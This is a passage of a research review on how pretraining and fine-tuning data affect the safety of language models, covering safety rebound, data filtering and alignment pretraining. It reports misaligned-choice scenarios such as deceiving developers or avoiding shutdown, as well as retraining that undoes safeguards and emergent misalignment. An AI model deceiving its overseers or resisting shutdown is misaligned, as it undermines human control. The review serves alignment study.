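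The experiments support the prediction about variety. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of safe responses, ranging from a single fixed template to many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster from the same starting rate, even when the later training used general instructions unrelated to safety. A loss of safety after unrelated training is better evidence of suppression than a loss after training on the opposite behaviour.

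The rebound also occurred in models that had learned to misbehave broadly from misaligned examples. They lost most of that behaviour after a few steps of training on harmless data. Both safe and misaligned models returned rapidly to the baseline however long the first stage had lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues had found that more first-stage training made the initial decline faster.

A model can return to its original behaviour and still retain effects of the training that changed it. Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it until their scores matched the pretrained baseline, and then repeated the first kind of training. Models that had spent longer in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster, even though they all began the repeat training from about the same score. The researchers call this the rehearsal priming effect and found it for safety,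 misalignment, and both positive and negative sentiment in film reviews.

In Huang and colleagues' theory, the first stage of training changes which responses the model favours within the aligned and non-aligned groups. Later training can restore the balance between the groups without undoing those changes. The remaining changes then increase the driving force towards misalignment when the model is trained on the original data again. A corrected model may therefore need little training to become misaligned again, and they warn developers not to judge alignment by behaviour alone.

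The effect is good evidence that reversed training leaves a trace, but the trace came from fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that flaws from pretraining persist in the same way. The researchers also tested only the theory's qualitative predictions, because they couldn't measure the forces in models of this size. The theory covers SFT on limited data, and nobody has yet extended it to DPO or RLHF.

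### Does longer pretraining make a model harder to change?

Elasticity suggests that more pretraining makes the original behaviour harder to displace. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can also make pretrained abilities easier to damage. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on the same instruction data. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% lower on a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning.

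These checkpoints came from a single run whose learning rate changed over time, which could have affected the result. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained much smaller models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, and let the learning rate fall to zero in each. Random noise of a fixed size and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate each did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. At first, the gains from extra pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity, but eventually they did not.

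The decline seen in OLMo-1B did not appear in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, which is untested, larger models may need more data to reach the same point. Llama 3 8B, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, had nearly 1,900 per parameter.

Ji and colleagues measured how fast models lost a behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while Springer and colleagues measured how much pretrained ability models lost during fine-tuning. The two sets of results may therefore not conflict, although the first suggests that more pretraining makes its effects more persistent and the second that it makes them more fragile. A model whose outputs are more sensitive to changes in its weights could lose both fine-tuned behaviour and pretrained ability more easily. Greater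 sensitivity might even explain the TinyLlama result without any tendency to return to pretrained behaviour.

The elasticity theorem implies that a model's fit to its pretraining text should be more stable when there is more of that text, but Springer and colleagues found that the same learning rate disturbed the fit more in models with more pretraining. Adding random noise to aligned models with different amounts of pretraining could separate the explanations. The noise should damage alignment more than general ability if pretrained behaviour is especially stable, but damage both if the models are just sensitive to change. Springer and colleagues tested capabilities, so their results don't show that longer pretraining makes safety training less durable.

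### Correcting the pretraining data

Developers can try to stop a model from learning a flaw in the first place. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an influential early attempt, compared five methods of using human preferences during pretraining. Conditional training worked best overall. In this method, a reward model scores the pretraining text, a label marks each passage as good or bad, and users later ask the model for text with the "good" label. Conditional training reduced undesirable content by up to a factor of ten and worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same kind of feedback.

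In the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), conditional training was less robust to prompts designed to provoke toxicity than a method that lowered the probability of bad text, and it did worse than filtering on a programming test. It also requires scoring the corpus, though this takes little compute compared with pretraining. It suppresses bad behaviour by design, because the model still learns from the bad text and relies on the label to avoid imitating it.

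Filtering the pretraining data comes closer to removal, at least for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without documents related to dangerous biology. The models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance on questions where they couldn't compare answer options. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation and caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

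The experiment also compared filtered models with a model whose knowledge had been suppressed, a comparison most studies of suppression lack. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models' knowledge of the subject did not improve. The unfiltered model had received circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts the internal processing of harmful material, but this protection quickly stopped working because the knowledge was still in the model. The filtered models also withstood much more retraining on the subject itself than earlier safeguards had, though their resistance had limits.

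The filtered models still answered questions well when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up what it had not learned. Circuit breaking helped prevent models from using such passages, which is a good reason to combine it with filtering. Teaching the models false information about the subject was meant to go further than filtering, but it often raised their scores, perhaps because it made them better at guessing.

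Filtering has been less successful against bad tendencies. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures, gave them the same kind of safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The mathematics training nearly quadrupled how often the model with ordinary pretraining complied with harmful requests. The table shows the compliance rate after that training, with each row from the third onwards adding to the one before.

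| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Plus unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus explanations of why things are harmful | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the result slightly worse, perhaps because the model never learned what an unsafe request looks like. The most successful version also had warning tags in unsafe pretraining text, which a decoding method can use to avoid harmful continuations. The rate was about 8% for this version and about 30% when the tags appeared only in fine-tuning. The decoding method may account for some of the reduction, so the 8% figure doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining on the weights.

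It is unclear whether the filtered models are less helpful. Maini and colleagues report modest over-refusal in their introduction, but no apparent loss of helpfulness in their section on the subject. It is also unclear how durable the benefit is. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of one of these filtered models and found that the variants did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered models.

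Pretraining on bad text may make the tendency it teaches easier to suppress. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. More forum text made the base models more toxic, but it also helped probes detect toxicity in their internal activity. When the researchers steered that activity away from toxicity as the models wrote, the models pretrained with moderate amounts of forum text produced the least toxic text. The probes improved by only about one percentage point on average, but by more in the components that mattered most for steering.

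O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation for these mixed results. Precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so filtering them out can prevent a model from learning it. A tendency to comply or insult requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text, so it helps to train the model on examples of what to avoid. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence better than a general rule for or against filtering. Some developers now use both filtering and post-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering sexual content and personal data from pretraining, then training a separate safety model from the same base and distilling both that model and a more capable one into the final model.

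### More text about aligned AI

Models also learn from their corpora how AI systems are expected to behave, and much of the text on that subject is about AI going wrong. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text affects models' own behavior. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on similar web text, varying how it portrayed AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training tokens came from synthetic documents, which were about misaligned AI for one model and aligned AI for the other.

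They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one set of scenarios but not those in a second, held-out set.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
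|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The held-out result means the models hadn't simply memorised answers to particular scenarios. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, so the trained models could have learned to recognise the style of an aligned option. Extra text about misaligned AI had a small harmful effect, which didn't extend to the held-out questions. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it didn't require filtering.

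Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same SFT and DPO. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model pretrained with extra text about aligned AI chose it 9% of the time. The gap had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25, or from 2.1 to 1.7 in log-odds. Post-training slightly raised misalignment in the model with the extra text, which the researchers attribute to safety data that mostly covered misuse and toxicity, not deception or power-seeking.

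The model with extra text about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the one with ordinary pretraining. As with the forum text, seeing bad examples may have made the behaviour easier to correct in post-training. So pretraining affected the final model, but a worse base model did not reliably lead to a worse assistant.

The models trained with extra text about aligned AI scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven ability tests. Tice and colleagues consider this a small loss, but the version that received the text throughout pretraining lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests. They trained only one model per condition and used no reinforcement learning after DPO, so the benefit could be weaker in a modern assistant. The benefit survived further training on harmless data, but the extra text did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. This is evidence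 against the idea that better examples of AI behaviour are enough to prevent emergent misalignment.

The timing of the extra text made little difference. In a separate comparison after post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% when the documents about aligned AI appeared throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they appeared only in the final 1% of base-model training. By that stage the model had already been trained on nearly all of the ordinary web text, so the benefit doesn't depend on keeping it from learning about misaligned AI. Developers can try this kind of correction on an existing base model, but it will probably compete with what the model has learned rather than erase it.
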